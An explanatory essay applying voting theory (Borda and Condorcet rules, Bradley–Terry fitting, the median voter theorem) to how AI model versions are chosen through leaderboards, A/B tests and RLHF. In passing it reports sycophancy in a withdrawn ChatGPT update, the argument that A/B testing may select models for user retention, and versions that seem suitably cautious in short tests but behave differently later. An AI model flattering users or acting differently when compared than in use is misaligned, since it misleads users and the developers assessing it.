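# What AI systems converge to when selected by majority vote against rival versions

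## What it means to choose an AI system by majority vote

A vote-selected AI system is one that its developer keeps, releases or trains further because more people preferred it to a rival version. Chatbots are the most familiar example. A developer makes many versions of a chatbot, shows people answers from two versions side by side, and uses their preferences to decide which version to keep. The versions are the candidates, and the voters may be ordinary users, paid raters or participants in an experiment. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn many preferences into one decision, dates back to the eighteenth century and helps explain what such a process favours in the long run.

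The process runs in rounds, each starting with one version in service. The developer makes a challenger from that version, for instance by training it further or changing its standing instructions. Voters compare the two, and each tends to choose the one whose behavior is closer to what they want. If the challenger gets more votes, it goes into service and becomes the basis for the next challenger. If it loses, the developer discards it and tries another.

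Some companies run this loop very fast. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer*, a company post about its coding model, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects users' interactions with the current version, converts them into reward signals, uses those to update the model, checks the result for regressions and deploys it. This is a vote only in a loose sense, because Cursor infers approval from what users do.

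Economists who model elections often assume that candidates care only about winning and so adopt whatever platform attracts the most votes. Repeated selection by majority vote can produce AI versions that behave the same way, even if the versions want nothing, because each round keeps the version that pleases more voters and later versions are built from it. The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that if updates were random mutations, and a company kept only those that raised its chosen measure of success, the company would be running an evolutionary algorithm, whatever its engineers had meant each update to do.

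The analogy has limits. A human candidate can announce a new platform overnight, whereas a developer can reach a new version only by modifying an existing one. Developers also screen versions for safety, cost and accuracy, so some versions that would have won are never put to a vote. The selection pressure may also be weak. The same post points out that a yes-or-no decision on an update carries only one bit of information, and its author doubted that live testing had yet done much to shape how models behave. Election theory therefore predicts the direction of selection better than its speed.

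### Where such votes take place

In the simplest form, each person votes for one of two AI systems, and the majority's choice is used for everyone. For example, players in an investment game experiment voted on how an AI system should share out their returns.

A public leaderboard collects votes on many pairs of models. The best known is Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and votes by people who already know the names do not affect the ranking. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* that people had submitted more than 10 million of these comparisons by June 2026, and that Arena's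 paid evaluation service for AI developers and other companies had reached $100 million in annualized revenue.

A leaderboard ranks models without removing any of them. It becomes a selection process when developers act on the results. They can do so before release, because Arena lets them enter unreleased variants under codenames and compare the results. Arena, then called LMArena, wrote that its users' preferences had already changed how developers train models and which ones they release. Arena has an interest in saying so, but developers' willingness to pay for the results also supports the claim.

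Companies also test new versions live through A/B tests, in which a company gives the new version to a small share of its users, leaves the rest with the old one, and compares how the two groups respond. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. A candidate version first went through automated evaluations, hands-on trials by staff and safety checks. A small number of users then received it, and OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and their patterns of use. OpenAI published the account because one update passed the user test in April 2025 and the company withdrew it days later.

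Of those three signals, only the side-by-side choice is a vote in the ordinary sense. Usage shows whether people come back, which they do for many reasons, including habit. The forum post on A/B testing argues that companies probably watch retention more closely than helpfulness, because retention is easier to measure and more directly tied to revenue. The author infers this from general industry practice, without access to the companies' internal measures.

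The last form takes place during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same request. The developer uses their choices to fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. The voters judge single answers, and a version's standing depends on all the answers it tends to give.

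Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, closely link this kind of training to elections. They proved that only one family of measures of a model's quality respects both the preferences in the data and how often the model gives each answer. That family is win rates, meaning how often people prefer the model's answers to an opponent's, possibly after rescaling each probability of winning. The opponent can be a fixed older model or a second model that is also being trained to win.

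### A collective vote and a market

In all these forms, people who vote for the loser may still end up with the winner. Suppose three users prefer version A and two prefer version B. In a collective vote, all five get A. In a market, by contrast, three use A and two use B, and a company can support itself by serving those two.

Teams switch AI models often. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release them*, reported data from the cloud company Vercel that put the half-life of an AI model at about six weeks, with most traffic going to models less than two months old. Teams that switch this readily need only find an available model that suits them, without having to win over a majority.

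Most users of a consumer chatbot can leave for a competitor, but while they stay they get the default the company has chosen. When ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that "a single default can't capture every preference." The theory of elections applies to the choice of that default. It applies most strongly where a single system serves everyone and nobody can opt out, and less strongly where users can easily leave or can adjust the system to their own taste.

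### The winner depends on how one counts

Which version most people prefer depends only on the voters when there are two versions, but also on the counting rule when there are three or more. Suppose there are five voters. Three rank A first, B second and C third, and the other two rank B first, C second and A third. The table gives the share of the five votes that each version wins against each other version.

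| Version | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate | Contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

A beats both B and C by 3 votes to 2, so it is the Condorcet winner, the version that beats every rival in head-to-head majority votes. A is also the first choice of three of the five voters. Yet B has a higher average win rate, known as the Borda score, because all five voters prefer B to C. The traditional Borda count, which awards two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third, gives the same order: 7 points for B, 6 for A and 2 for C.

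Neither answer is a mistake. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability over strong support in any particular contest. No voter ranks B last, while two out of five rank A last. The usual complaint is that such a rule rewards bland compromises over distinctive options that some people love and others dislike.

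A second objection to the Borda rule is that C can change the winner even though no voter puts it first. Without C, A leads B by 60% to 40% under either rule. If a near-copy of C is added instead, B's average rises to 80% while A's stays at 60%. Whoever decides which candidates enter can therefore affect which one wins. This matters for AI because near-copies are easy to produce. Halpern and colleagues note that the same substantive answer can appear in a set of candidates in many wordings, and the number of wordings may reflect the sampling procedure as much as anybody's preference.

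Voters can exploit the rule too. If the three supporters of A insincerely rank B last, B's average drops to 40%, C's rises to 50% and A wins with 60%. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, warned that paid raters have a similar incentive to misreport their views when a company trains a model on their comparisons.

The form of selection can settle which rule applies. Suppose a company starts with C and tests challengers one at a time against the version in service, with all five people voting. B replaces C by 5 to 0, A replaces B by 3 to 2, and after that neither B nor C can dislodge A. Changing the order of the challengers makes no difference to the final result, provided each gets its turn against the version in service. A company that instead ranked all three versions by average win rate would release B. (Some electorates have no Condorcet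 winner at all, and for them *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes a random mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average.)

### What a Bradley–Terry score counts

Both Arena's ratings and the standard reward models in RLHF rest on one formula, the Bradley–Terry model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it as follows. Each item has a hidden strength, and a comparison between two items is a noisy reflection of their strengths. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of A and B, the probability that a judge prefers A is

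P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

The probability that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Equivalently, the odds of A beating B are e^(r(A) − r(B)).

This is a strong assumption, because it ties the result of each contest to the results of the others. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath, A beats B with probability 0.6 (odds of 1.5) and B beats C with probability 0.7 (odds of about 2.33). Under the formula the odds multiply, so A must beat C at odds of 3.5, a probability of about 0.778. Real votes don't have to follow this pattern. In the example with five voters, A beats B with 60% of the vote and B beats C with 100%, yet A gets only 60% against C.

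To fit the model, a developer finds the scores that make the observed votes most probable. If the formula cannot match every contest, the fitted scores are a compromise that amounts to a voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that these scores rank the answers exactly by Borda score when data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and each answer can take any score. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity behind this result to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

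The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, no small change to any one answer's score improves the match with the data. It follows by calculus that each answer's average win rate under the formula must equal its average win rate in the votes. Against a given set of opponents, a higher score always gives a higher average under the formula, so the answer with the higher average in the votes must have the higher score.

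Fitting the formula to the five voters, with C's score set at zero, gives A a score of about 1.24 and B about 1.55. Under these scores, B should beat A 58% of the time, but in the actual vote B loses to A by 40% to 60%. A should beat C 78% of the time, and B should beat C 82% of the time. All three predictions are wrong, but each system's average win rate against its two rivals is exactly right, at 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C.

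A developer can get a different rule by changing the data before fitting. Suppose the developer first replaces each set of votes with its majority verdict, so that "A over B, 3 to 2" becomes "A over B". Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that the fitted scores then rank answers by the number of majority contests they win, which social choice theorists call the Copeland rule. The scores still rank answers by average win rate, but each contest now counts as 100% or 0%, so that average is the fraction of contests an answer wins. A has two wins, B one and C none, so A comes first. A Condorcet winner always comes first under this rule, because it wins every contest and each rival loses at least one.

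Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects use the rule that takes the majority verdict first. Xiao and colleagues believe that developers usually pay only one person to judge each pair, because a second opinion would double the cost. With one judge per pair, the vote in every contest is again 100% or 0%, so the two rules coincide. Xiao and colleagues see this as one reason RLHF works as well as it does.

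The coincidence is weaker than it looks, because a single person then decides each contest. Suppose the developer draws one of the five voters at random for each of the three pairs. B wins both its contests 40% of the time, while A, the majority's favourite, wins both of its contests only 36% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no version wins outright.

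*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every method of training on preferences implicitly contains a rule for collective decisions. On this view, seemingly technical details, such as whether to merge several raters' verdicts before fitting, also affect whose preferences prevail. The older view treats disagreement as noise around one correct answer. It is often impossible to tell from the data alone which view fits. A 60% share for A, for example, may mean that three voters in five always prefer A, or that every voter leans slightly towards A and sometimes picks B.

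The match with the Borda rule is exact only under the conditions of the proof, and real systems depart from them. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, lists several departures, including datasets that contain some kinds of answer more often than others and different groups of raters judging different pairs. Arena deliberately samples models unequally. LMArena explained that new and highly rated models appear in more contests so that their ratings settle quickly and visitors see good answers. Unequal sampling could change the winner in the example with five voters. If each contest involving C takes place less than half as often as the contest between A and B, the fitted scores put A ahead of B.

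Reward models also depart from the proof because they cannot set each answer's score independently. They have to score answers that nobody has judged, so they rely on features that many answers share. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a reward model that only adds up weighted features cannot reproduce the Borda rule in general. Halpern and colleagues describe a worse failure of such models, in which the best-fitting scores can rank one answer above another even though every rater prefers the second.

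## Why two rivals on a single issue converge on the median voter

In a contest between two versions, the one that more people prefer wins under any counting rule. The outcome of a long run of such contests depends on what people disagree about. The simplest case is a disagreement that fits on one scale, such as how cautious a chatbot should be with risky requests. Each voter has an ideal point on that scale, and the median voter's ideal point has as many others on one side as on the other. Under a few conditions, two rivals competing for a majority both end up there.

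The idea comes from *Stability in Competition* (Hotelling, 1929), which describes two sellers on a street with customers living all along it. A seller who moves towards the other keeps the customers behind and gains some of those in between, so the two end up close together. Hotelling saw American parties doing the same. The Democrats had once opposed protective tariffs, but they could move towards the Republican position without losing committed free-traders, who would still like the Republicans less.

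In 1948 another economist, Duncan Black, proved the central result about voting, which is that the median voter's favourite option beats any alternative if the options differ in only one respect (summarised in Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991, *Aggregation and Social Choice*). Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, then applied Hotelling's street model to elections, treating each party as a team that makes policy only to gain votes.

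*On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* (d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse, 1979) showed that Hotelling's claim about shops does not follow from his market model, in which sellers also set prices. Elections have no prices, so the voting result still holds.

### Seven users and a chain of winners

Suppose seven users want a chatbot's level of caution to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 9 and 10, and each votes for whichever version is closer to the level they want. The median is 4. The developer starts with a version at 9 and tests challengers at 7, 3 and 4 in turn. In each vote, users below the halfway point between the two versions choose the lower one, and users above it choose the higher one.

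| Contest | Halfway point | Votes for the lower version | Votes for the higher version | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 against 7 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 7 against 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 against 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 against 5.1 | 4.55 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No other position can beat 4. A challenger above 4 loses the votes of the users at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a challenger below it loses those of the users at 4, 7, 9 and 10. The last row shows that the mean of the seven ideal points, about 5.1, loses to 4 by four votes to three.

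The chain swings from one side of the median to the other, but each winner is closer to it than the one before, at five steps away, then three, one and none. A developer who could alter caution by only one step at a time would also reach the median, since 8 would beat 9, 7 would beat 8, and so on down to 4. So on a single scale, requiring developers to build each version from an earlier one does little harm.

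### The proof

Take any two versions. Everyone whose ideal point is below the halfway point votes for the lower version, and everyone above it votes for the higher one. If the median voter is below the halfway point, so is everybody to the median voter's left, and together they make a majority. The same holds in reverse. The version closer to the median voter's ideal point therefore always wins. (With an even number of voters there can be two middle ideal points, and any two versions placed between them may tie.)

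Now suppose that two rivals can each choose a position. Osborne (1995), in *Spatial models of political competition under plurality rule*, proves in a few lines that they must both choose the median:

1. A rival can always tie by copying the other's position, so nobody has to settle for losing. Any stable pair of positions must be a tie.
2. If the two are tied anywhere except at the median, either of them can win outright by moving there.
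3. If both are at the median, whoever leaves it loses.

Osborne adds that the result is the same if the rivals move one after the other. That order is closer to how developers work, since each challenger faces a version already in use.

The proof assumes that versions lie on a single scale and that each voter likes a version less the further it is from that voter's ideal point. It also assumes that everyone votes and that there are two rivals, who care only about winning, know what voters want and deliver what they offered. Some of these assumptions can be dropped without changing the result much, but others are essential.

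### One scale, and one peak for each voter

Economists call a voter's preferences single-peaked if the voter has one ideal point and likes positions less the further they are from it in either direction. *Duncan Black* (Vlek 2009) recounts that Black expected this pattern for numerical questions such as the school-leaving age. A quick test is to ask a voter to rank three positions on the scale, since a voter with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle one last.

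Some chatbot users would fail that test. Suppose the choice is between answering a risky question fully, answering it partly and refusing. One user wants as much of an answer as possible. Another likes the partial answer best and prefers a refusal to a full answer. A third likes refusal best, would accept a full answer, and likes the partial answer least because it seems evasive. The full answer then beats the partial one by two votes to one, the partial answer beats refusal, and refusal beats the full answer. Each version therefore loses to another, even though the three can be ordered by caution. Such cycles are much more common when voters care about several issues at once.

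The proof also assumes that a step too much caution is as bad as a step too little. Black's result holds without this assumption. Suppose the user at 4 thinks a reckless chatbot is far worse than a timid one and so prefers 7 to 3. Then 7 beats 3 by four votes to three, even though 3 is nearer the median, but 4 still beats both.

### Rivals with aims of their own

Developers may care about how a chatbot behaves as well as whether people choose it. Even two rivals who care only about the resulting policy will meet at the median if they know where it is and their ideal points lie on opposite sides of it. Duggan (2004) presents this theorem in *Candidate Objectives and Electoral Equilibrium* and credits it to Wittman, Calvert and Roemer.

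Suppose one developer's ideal is 1, the other's is 9, and the median voter's is 4. If they offer 2 and 7, then 2 wins. The losing developer would rather win with 5 than live with 2, so it offers 5 and takes the majority. Its rival would rather win with 4 than live with 5, so it offers 4. They keep responding to each other this way until both offer 4. Their convictions give them a reason to compete, because the loser has to live with the other's policy.

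If both developers lean the same way, the pressure weakens, and voters can't rely on competition to remove the shared bias. Suppose the developers' ideals are 6 and 8. By Osborne's version of the theorem, the outcome can then settle anywhere between 4 and 6. Both could stay at 6 indefinitely because, although either could win by offering 5, neither wants less caution than 6.

Uncertainty about the voters changes the picture again. Rivals who care only about winning still converge, but on a best guess. Suppose both think the median voter is equally likely to be at 3, 4 or 8. A version at 4 then has at least a two-in-three chance of beating any version elsewhere, so both choose 4. Duggan gives the general rule, which is that they meet at the median of the possible medians. (If instead each voter's own choice is partly random, rivals may head for the mean.)

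Duggan shows that rivals with convictions never choose the same position when they are unsure of the voters, because from any shared position at least one of them can move towards its own ideal and still have some chance of winning. In his example, the scale runs from 0 to 1, the rivals' ideals are the two ends, and the median voter is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. Each rival's loss is the square of the distance between the winning position and its own ideal, and the rivals settle at 1/4 and 3/4.

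The rival whose ideal is 0 wins half the time at 1/4, with an expected loss of about 0.31. Moving to the centre would raise its chance of winning to 62.5%, but its expected loss would rise to about 0.37 because it would be winning with a policy it likes much less. The gap between the rivals' positions shrinks towards zero as they become more certain where the median is. Good user research should therefore move developers' positions closer together, whatever they privately believe.

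All this assumes that people want different things, but they may share a goal and disagree about how to reach it. *Signaling Character in Electoral Competition* (Kartik and McAfee, 2005) and *Candidate Opinions versus Voter Opinions* (McMurray, 2025) both study candidates who know something that voters do not. In McMurray's model, voters and candidates each have private evidence about which policy is best. The most robust outcome seems to be that candidates polarize and effectively ignore their own evidence.

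Convergence also depends on whether candidates keep their promises. Osborne describes the economist Alesina's observation that if winners can do as they please, voters have no reason to believe announcements. Whoever wins then carries out their own favourite policy, and the rivals' policies do not converge at all. Politicians who expect to stand again, however, have some reason to keep their word.

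This premise is in one way easier to meet with AI versions, since users compare actual answers rather than manifestos. But they usually see only a few answers. If a version seems suitably cautious in a short comparison but behaves differently over months of use, the majority has chosen it on a mistaken view of how cautious it is.

### Three or more versions at once

With three rivals and one vote per person, a version at the median can lose. Suppose two versions are at 4 and a third appears at 5. The third wins with three votes, from the users at 7, 9 and 10, while the two at 4 get two votes each.

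Osborne proved that, for almost any spread of voters, three or more rivals who would rather stay out than lose have no stable set of positions. *Equilibrium Computation in the Hotelling-Downs Model of Spatial Competition* (Bhaskar and Pyne, 2024) reports the same for three candidates who each want as many votes as possible, apart from very special cases. For more than three, Bhaskar and Pyne's earlier work found a rough substitute, spacing the candidates evenly through the voters. Four candidates would stand at the 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles, and none could then gain more than a fifth of the vote by moving. This guarantee is weak because a gain of that size would decide most elections.

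The threat of a newcomer can keep two established rivals apart. In a model by Palfrey, which Osborne describes, two parties choose positions knowing that a third will follow. If voters are spread evenly, the first two settle a quarter of the way in from each end and the third takes the middle. Downs argued that parties also stay apart because a party can't jump over its neighbour without seeming unreliable. In a country with several clusters of voters, each party therefore stays with its own cluster. Sellers on Hotelling's street don't face this limit, so the middle seller, squeezed from both sides, jumps to the outside, and the positions never settle.

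A developer who tests versions in pairs avoids vote splitting, because the version at 4 still beats every other version head to head. Ranking by average win rate partly brings the problem back, since the winner then depends on which other versions are entered. If the candidates are at 4, 7, 8 and 9, the version at 4 wins all three of its contests by four votes to three, for an average of 57%. The version at 7 loses to 4 but gets five of the seven votes against each of the other two, so it ranks first with an average of 62%.

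### Quality and character

Besides differing in their position on a scale, one version may be better at the work than another. Political scientists use "valence" for qualities that every voter wants more of. *A model of candidate location when one candidate has a valence advantage* (Groseclose, 2001) gives character, charisma, name recognition and intelligence as examples.

A version with an advantage of this kind can win without sitting at the median. Suppose a new version is so much more capable that every user would accept three extra steps of unwanted caution to have it. Placed at 6, it beats a rival at 4 by seven votes to none, because even the users at 1 and 2 accept the extra caution in exchange for the added capability. It could sit anywhere less than three steps from the median and still beat every rival that lacks the advantage. So if ever more capable versions keep winning, that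 is poor evidence that they behave as the median user wants.

Bernhardt, Buisseret and Hidir (2019) modelled two parties that want both a majority in a legislature and as many seats as possible. When one party has a small advantage, both still aim at the median voter. When the advantage is moderate, the stronger party stays at the centre and the weaker one retreats to its core supporters. When the advantage is large, the stronger party moves towards its opponent to win over the opponent's moderates as well.

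Character is a special case because voters may infer it from a candidate's position. In Kartik and McAfee's model, some candidates always state their honest view and the rest say whatever will win. Voters care about policy but also want a candidate with character. If every opportunist stood exactly at the median, voters would know that a candidate standing slightly to one side was honest, and would elect that candidate. So opportunists choose positions unpredictably around the median, favouring the centre more than honest candidates do, and voters take a position far from the centre as a sign of honesty.

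Kartik and McAfee illustrate this with the Flemish Liberal Party in Belgium. In 1994 it promised to adopt whatever policy a public poll favoured, and it lost badly to a less centrist party. In 1999 it dropped the poll, took a less centrist line and won. Kartik and McAfee acknowledge that these results could have many causes. A chatbot that agrees with everyone might similarly lose votes, but only among users who notice.

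### Voters who stay away

Downs doubted that everyone would keep voting as the rivals moved closer together. People at the extremes might see too little difference between them to bother voting. If most voters are in the middle, the parties lose few votes this way and still converge. If voters form two large camps with few people between them, Downs expected each party to stay with its camp, because it would lose more votes at its own end than it gained in the centre.

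Abstention can change the winning position even when rivals converge on the same one. Suppose the seven users ignore any version more than two steps from their ideal. Then 3 beats 4 by three votes to one, because the users at 7, 9 and 10, whose votes previously made 4 win, now abstain.

Osborne is more sceptical that abstention keeps rivals from converging. A candidate who moves towards an opponent gives some of their own supporters less reason to vote, but gives the opponent's supporters less reason too. By adopting the opponent's position, the candidate can at least secure a tie. When Osborne wrote, nobody had produced an example in which rational abstention alone kept two rivals from converging.

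He also describes a model by Ledyard in which each person weighs the burden of voting against the chance of changing the result. The rivals still converge, but on the position with the greatest total benefit to voters, which may not be the median. Oddly, nobody then has any reason to vote, because the rivals are identical.

User tests also reach only a sample of users. If three of the seven users, picked at random, decide between 4 and 5, the version at 5 wins 37% of the time. Large samples make this result rare, but a contest this close needs a much larger sample than a lopsided one.

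### Is the median a good place to end up?

The best argument for the median is that every other position has a majority against it. In *One Vote, One Value*, the statistician Galton (1907) used this argument to defend the median as the right way to combine a group's estimates. He objected to the average because it "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness" (quoted in *Statistical Investigations*).

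If the user at 10 claims to want 100, the mean of the seven users' stated positions jumps from about 5.1 to 18, while the median stays at 4. Lying about one's ideal point doesn't help under the median rule. The user at 9, for example, could shift the result only by claiming to want something below 4, which would move it further from 9. Vlek notes that groups of voters can't gain by lying together either.

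The median is hard to beat and hard to manipulate, but whether it also gives the highest average welfare depends on how harm grows with distance from a user's ideal. If every step does every user the same harm, the median is best, because the seven users' distances from 4 add up to 20 steps, compared with about 21.1 from the mean. If harm grows with the square of the distance, so that being far off is especially bad, the mean is best, with a total of about 75 compared with 84 for the median.

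People may also differ in how much they care. Suppose each step of distance matters twice as much to the users at 7, 9 and 10 as it does to the others. The total loss is then 34 at 4 and 28 at 7, but 4 still wins by four votes to three, because a vote records which version a person prefers, not how strongly.

Black (1991), in *Arrow's Work and the Normative Theory of Committees*, held that a good procedure picks the option that stands highest on average in the members' rankings. He accepted more than one kind of average, so he did not claim that the median was the only acceptable choice.

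Convergence is most wasteful when both rivals stay available. Hotelling pointed out that two shops at the centre of a street leave some customers half the street's length away, while shops at the quarter points would put everyone within a quarter. A choice between 3 and 9 would likewise cut the seven users' total distance from 20 steps to 7. Selection by majority vote keeps only one version in service, so users lose this gain unless the developer also offers a setting they can change.

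### Whose median it is

The theorem concerns only the people who vote. This is harmless in Downs's model democracy, where by definition every sane, law-abiding adult whom the government rules has exactly one vote. Tests of AI systems have no such rule about who votes.

Suppose the seven users work with an assistant that handles other people's records, and four of those people want caution levels of 8, 8, 9 and 10. Those four never see a comparison, so the assistant settles at 4. If they voted too, the median of the eleven would be 8.

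Even among users, the winning position is the median of the votes cast. If the user at 1 submits five comparisons for every one that each other user submits, and the developer counts them all, the winning position drops from 4 to 2. Downs noticed a related inequality in ordinary elections: when voters are poorly informed, people who can sway others have more influence than their single vote, so parties would be foolish to treat everyone alike.

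The result also depends on how votes are grouped. Osborne describes elections to a legislature in which two parties each run on a single platform, and both choose the median of the districts' medians. A company that keeps whichever version wins in most of its markets would likewise end up with a version at the median of the markets' medians. Suppose there are three markets of three users each, with ideal points of 1, 6 and 7 in the first; 2, 6 and 8 in the second; and 1, 2 and 3 in the third. A version at 6, the median of the three medians, beats a version at 3 in two of the three markets, although five of the nine users prefer 3.

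## Whether rivals converge in practice

Rival candidates for the US House of Representatives have stayed far apart, even though conditions there seem to favor convergence. Most seats are a contest between two parties, and the winner's votes on bills are public. *Candidate Positioning in U.S. House Elections* (Ansolabehere, Snyder and Stewart, 2001) covers candidates from 1874 to 1996 and finds that they mostly took their national party's positions and moderated very little to suit their own districts.

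This is strong evidence against full convergence, in which both candidates would offer the same thing. Rivals with convictions may still move partway toward what voters want without ever adopting the same position. Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004) devised a way to test for this partial convergence in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*

### A test using close elections

If voters pull candidates towards the centre, a candidate in a weak position should compromise more than one who expects to win. Making the Democrats stronger in a district should therefore move both candidates to the left, since the Democrat can be more partisan and the Republican has to compromise more. This is hard to test because districts where Democrats are strong also differ from others in income, region and much else.

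Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by using elections that one party had barely won. Districts where the Democrat got 50.5% of the vote should be much like districts where the Democrat got 49.5%, because luck could have changed either result. Holding the seat gives the winning party a large advantage at the next election, so electoral strength is assigned almost at random among these districts.

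The study scored each representative's voting record from 0 to 100, using ratings by the liberal group Americans for Democratic Action, in which a higher score is more liberal. The main sample had 915 elections between 1946 and 1995 in which the Democrat's share was between 48% and 52%. The calculation went as follows:

1. Where a Democrat had narrowly won, the representative elected next time scored 21.2 points higher than where a Republican had narrowly won.
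2. Part of this gap arises simply because the seat was more likely to stay Democratic. A narrow Democratic win raised the party's chance of winning the next election by 48 percentage points, and narrowly elected Democrats scored 47.6 points higher than narrowly elected Republicans. Multiplying the two gives about 22.8 points.
3. Anything left over would be a shift in the candidates' own positions. But 21.2 minus 22.8 is slightly below zero, and too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

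So voters decided which party's policies they got, but had no detectable influence on what those policies were. Lee and colleagues think the most likely reason is that candidates can't convincingly promise to moderate. They add that the result concerns only pressure from the general election, and that representatives may still reflect the views of their own party's voters.

The method depends on narrow wins being decided by luck. The two sets of districts were alike on most measures except the percentage of Black residents, and adjusting for such differences barely changed the estimates. Button later repeated the analysis with newer statistical methods in *A Replication of 'Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?'*. According to FORRT's *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, the results were the same.

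Fowler and Hall (2016), in *The Elusive Quest for Convergence*, found that legislators diverged just as much where their constituents had strong interests at stake. They examined eight policy areas to test whether candidates converge on the few issues their own voters care about most, as both candidates in a farming district might on farm policy.

Referendums allow a more direct check, because they show what a district's majority wanted on a particular law. In *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, Matsusaka (2025) compared 4,192 legislators' votes on 33 laws in 10 states with referendum results. The legislators sided with their district's majority 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. Their own ideology explained their votes better than their constituents' opinions did, and Matsusaka found no reliable sign that competitive elections brought legislators'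 votes closer to those opinions.

### How voters can punish extremists without producing moderates

Voters may still care whether a candidate is extreme. Hall (2015), in *What Happens When Extremists Win Primaries?*, studied House primaries from 1980 to 2010 in which a markedly more extreme candidate ran against a more moderate one. Hall estimated each candidate's position from the other politicians their donors had supported, a measure that closely tracked how the winners later voted in Congress. This study again treated the outcomes of close primaries as roughly random.

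When an extremist narrowly won a party's nomination, the party's share of the general-election vote fell by 9 to 13 percentage points, and its chance of winning the seat fell by 35 to 54 points. Democrats won so often against the more extreme Republicans that nominating one made a district's later voting record more liberal on average.

The estimate has since come down. Hall and Thompson (2025), in *Revising 'Who Punishes Extremist Nominees?'*, corrected their follow-up study covering 2006 to 2014. The extreme nominees had tended to run in districts where their party's last presidential candidate had done 6 to 12 points worse, so many would have struggled anyway. Hall and Thompson now advise against relying on that study's evidence. After adjusting for presidential votes, they found a penalty of about 4 to 5 points from 1980 to 2012. They think the penalty has probably changed recently, but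 warn that the method needs a great deal of data and can't show whether it has.

This kind of penalty can coexist with wide divergence because voters can only choose among the candidates who run. Suppose a district's median voter is at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. The Democrats choose their nominee from candidates at 1 and 3, and the Republicans from candidates at 7 and 9. If one party nominates its extremist and the other its moderate, the moderate wins. But the district can't elect a representative at 5, because nobody at 5 is running. Hall thinks the House is roughly like this, with even the more moderate candidate in a primary probably far from the district's median voter.

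Many districts also lean so heavily towards one party that the party wins whoever it nominates. In almost exactly half of all districts, the Democrat got more than 60% or less than 40% of the 2008 presidential vote. Hall found almost no penalty for nominating the extremist in districts that were safe for the party.

Political parties recruit candidates from their own ranks, so a Republican defeat does not make the next Republican resemble the Democrat who won. An AI developer builds its next challengers from the last winner, so the effect of even a mild preference for moderation can add up over many rounds. The House evidence is therefore weaker against convergence in AI than against convergence in politics. It does show that voting cannot select a version at the median if the developer never builds one.

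### Which causes of divergence apply to AI developers

Grofman (2004), in *Downs and Two-Party Convergence*, lists more than a dozen assumptions behind the standard prediction and argues that if almost any of them fails, the parties will stay somewhat apart. The problem of credible promises, which Lee and colleagues emphasise, is less serious for AI versions, but some of the other causes apply better to them.

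Developers who have convictions but are unsure what users want resemble the two rivals in Duggan's example. One wanted 0 and the other wanted 1. Both thought the median voter was equally likely to be anywhere in between, and they settled at 1/4 and 3/4. *A Vindication of Responsible Parties* (Bernhardt, Duggan and Squintani, 2008) studies what happens when winning also brings a prize, such as the benefits of office.

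The prize, b, is measured on the same scale as the rivals' losses from policy, which are squared distances from their ideals. In this example, their equation places each rival (1 − b)/4 from the centre. A prize of 0.5 brings them to 3/8 and 5/8, and a prize of 1 or more brings both to the centre. A prize of 1 is worth as much to a rival as getting its own ideal policy instead of its opponent's. Developers who care mainly about market share should therefore converge, while those with strong convictions should stay some distance apart.

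That distance can benefit voters. If both rivals stand at the centre, the average squared distance between the winning position and the median voter's ideal is 1/12. If they stand at 1/4 and 3/4, it is only 1/48, because voters can pick whichever turns out to be nearer. Bernhardt and colleagues prove that some separation benefits every voter if the rivals are unsure where the median is and voters' wishes tend to shift together. By the same reasoning, a developer who is unsure what users want would do better to test two clearly different versions than two copies of its best guess.

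**Primaries.** Grofman describes a model by McGann in which each party stands at the median of its own supporters, and voters support the nearer party. With voters spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two parties end up at 1/4 and 3/4. A company that tests new versions only on its existing users does something similar.

Rival chatbots may not converge if each company holds majority votes only among its own users. In the previous section's example, seven users want caution levels of 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 9 and 10. If two companies offer chatbots at 3 and 9, the users at 1 to 4 choose the first and the other three choose the second. The votes then keep the first chatbot between 2 and 3 and the second at 9, so neither moves towards 4, the median of all seven users.

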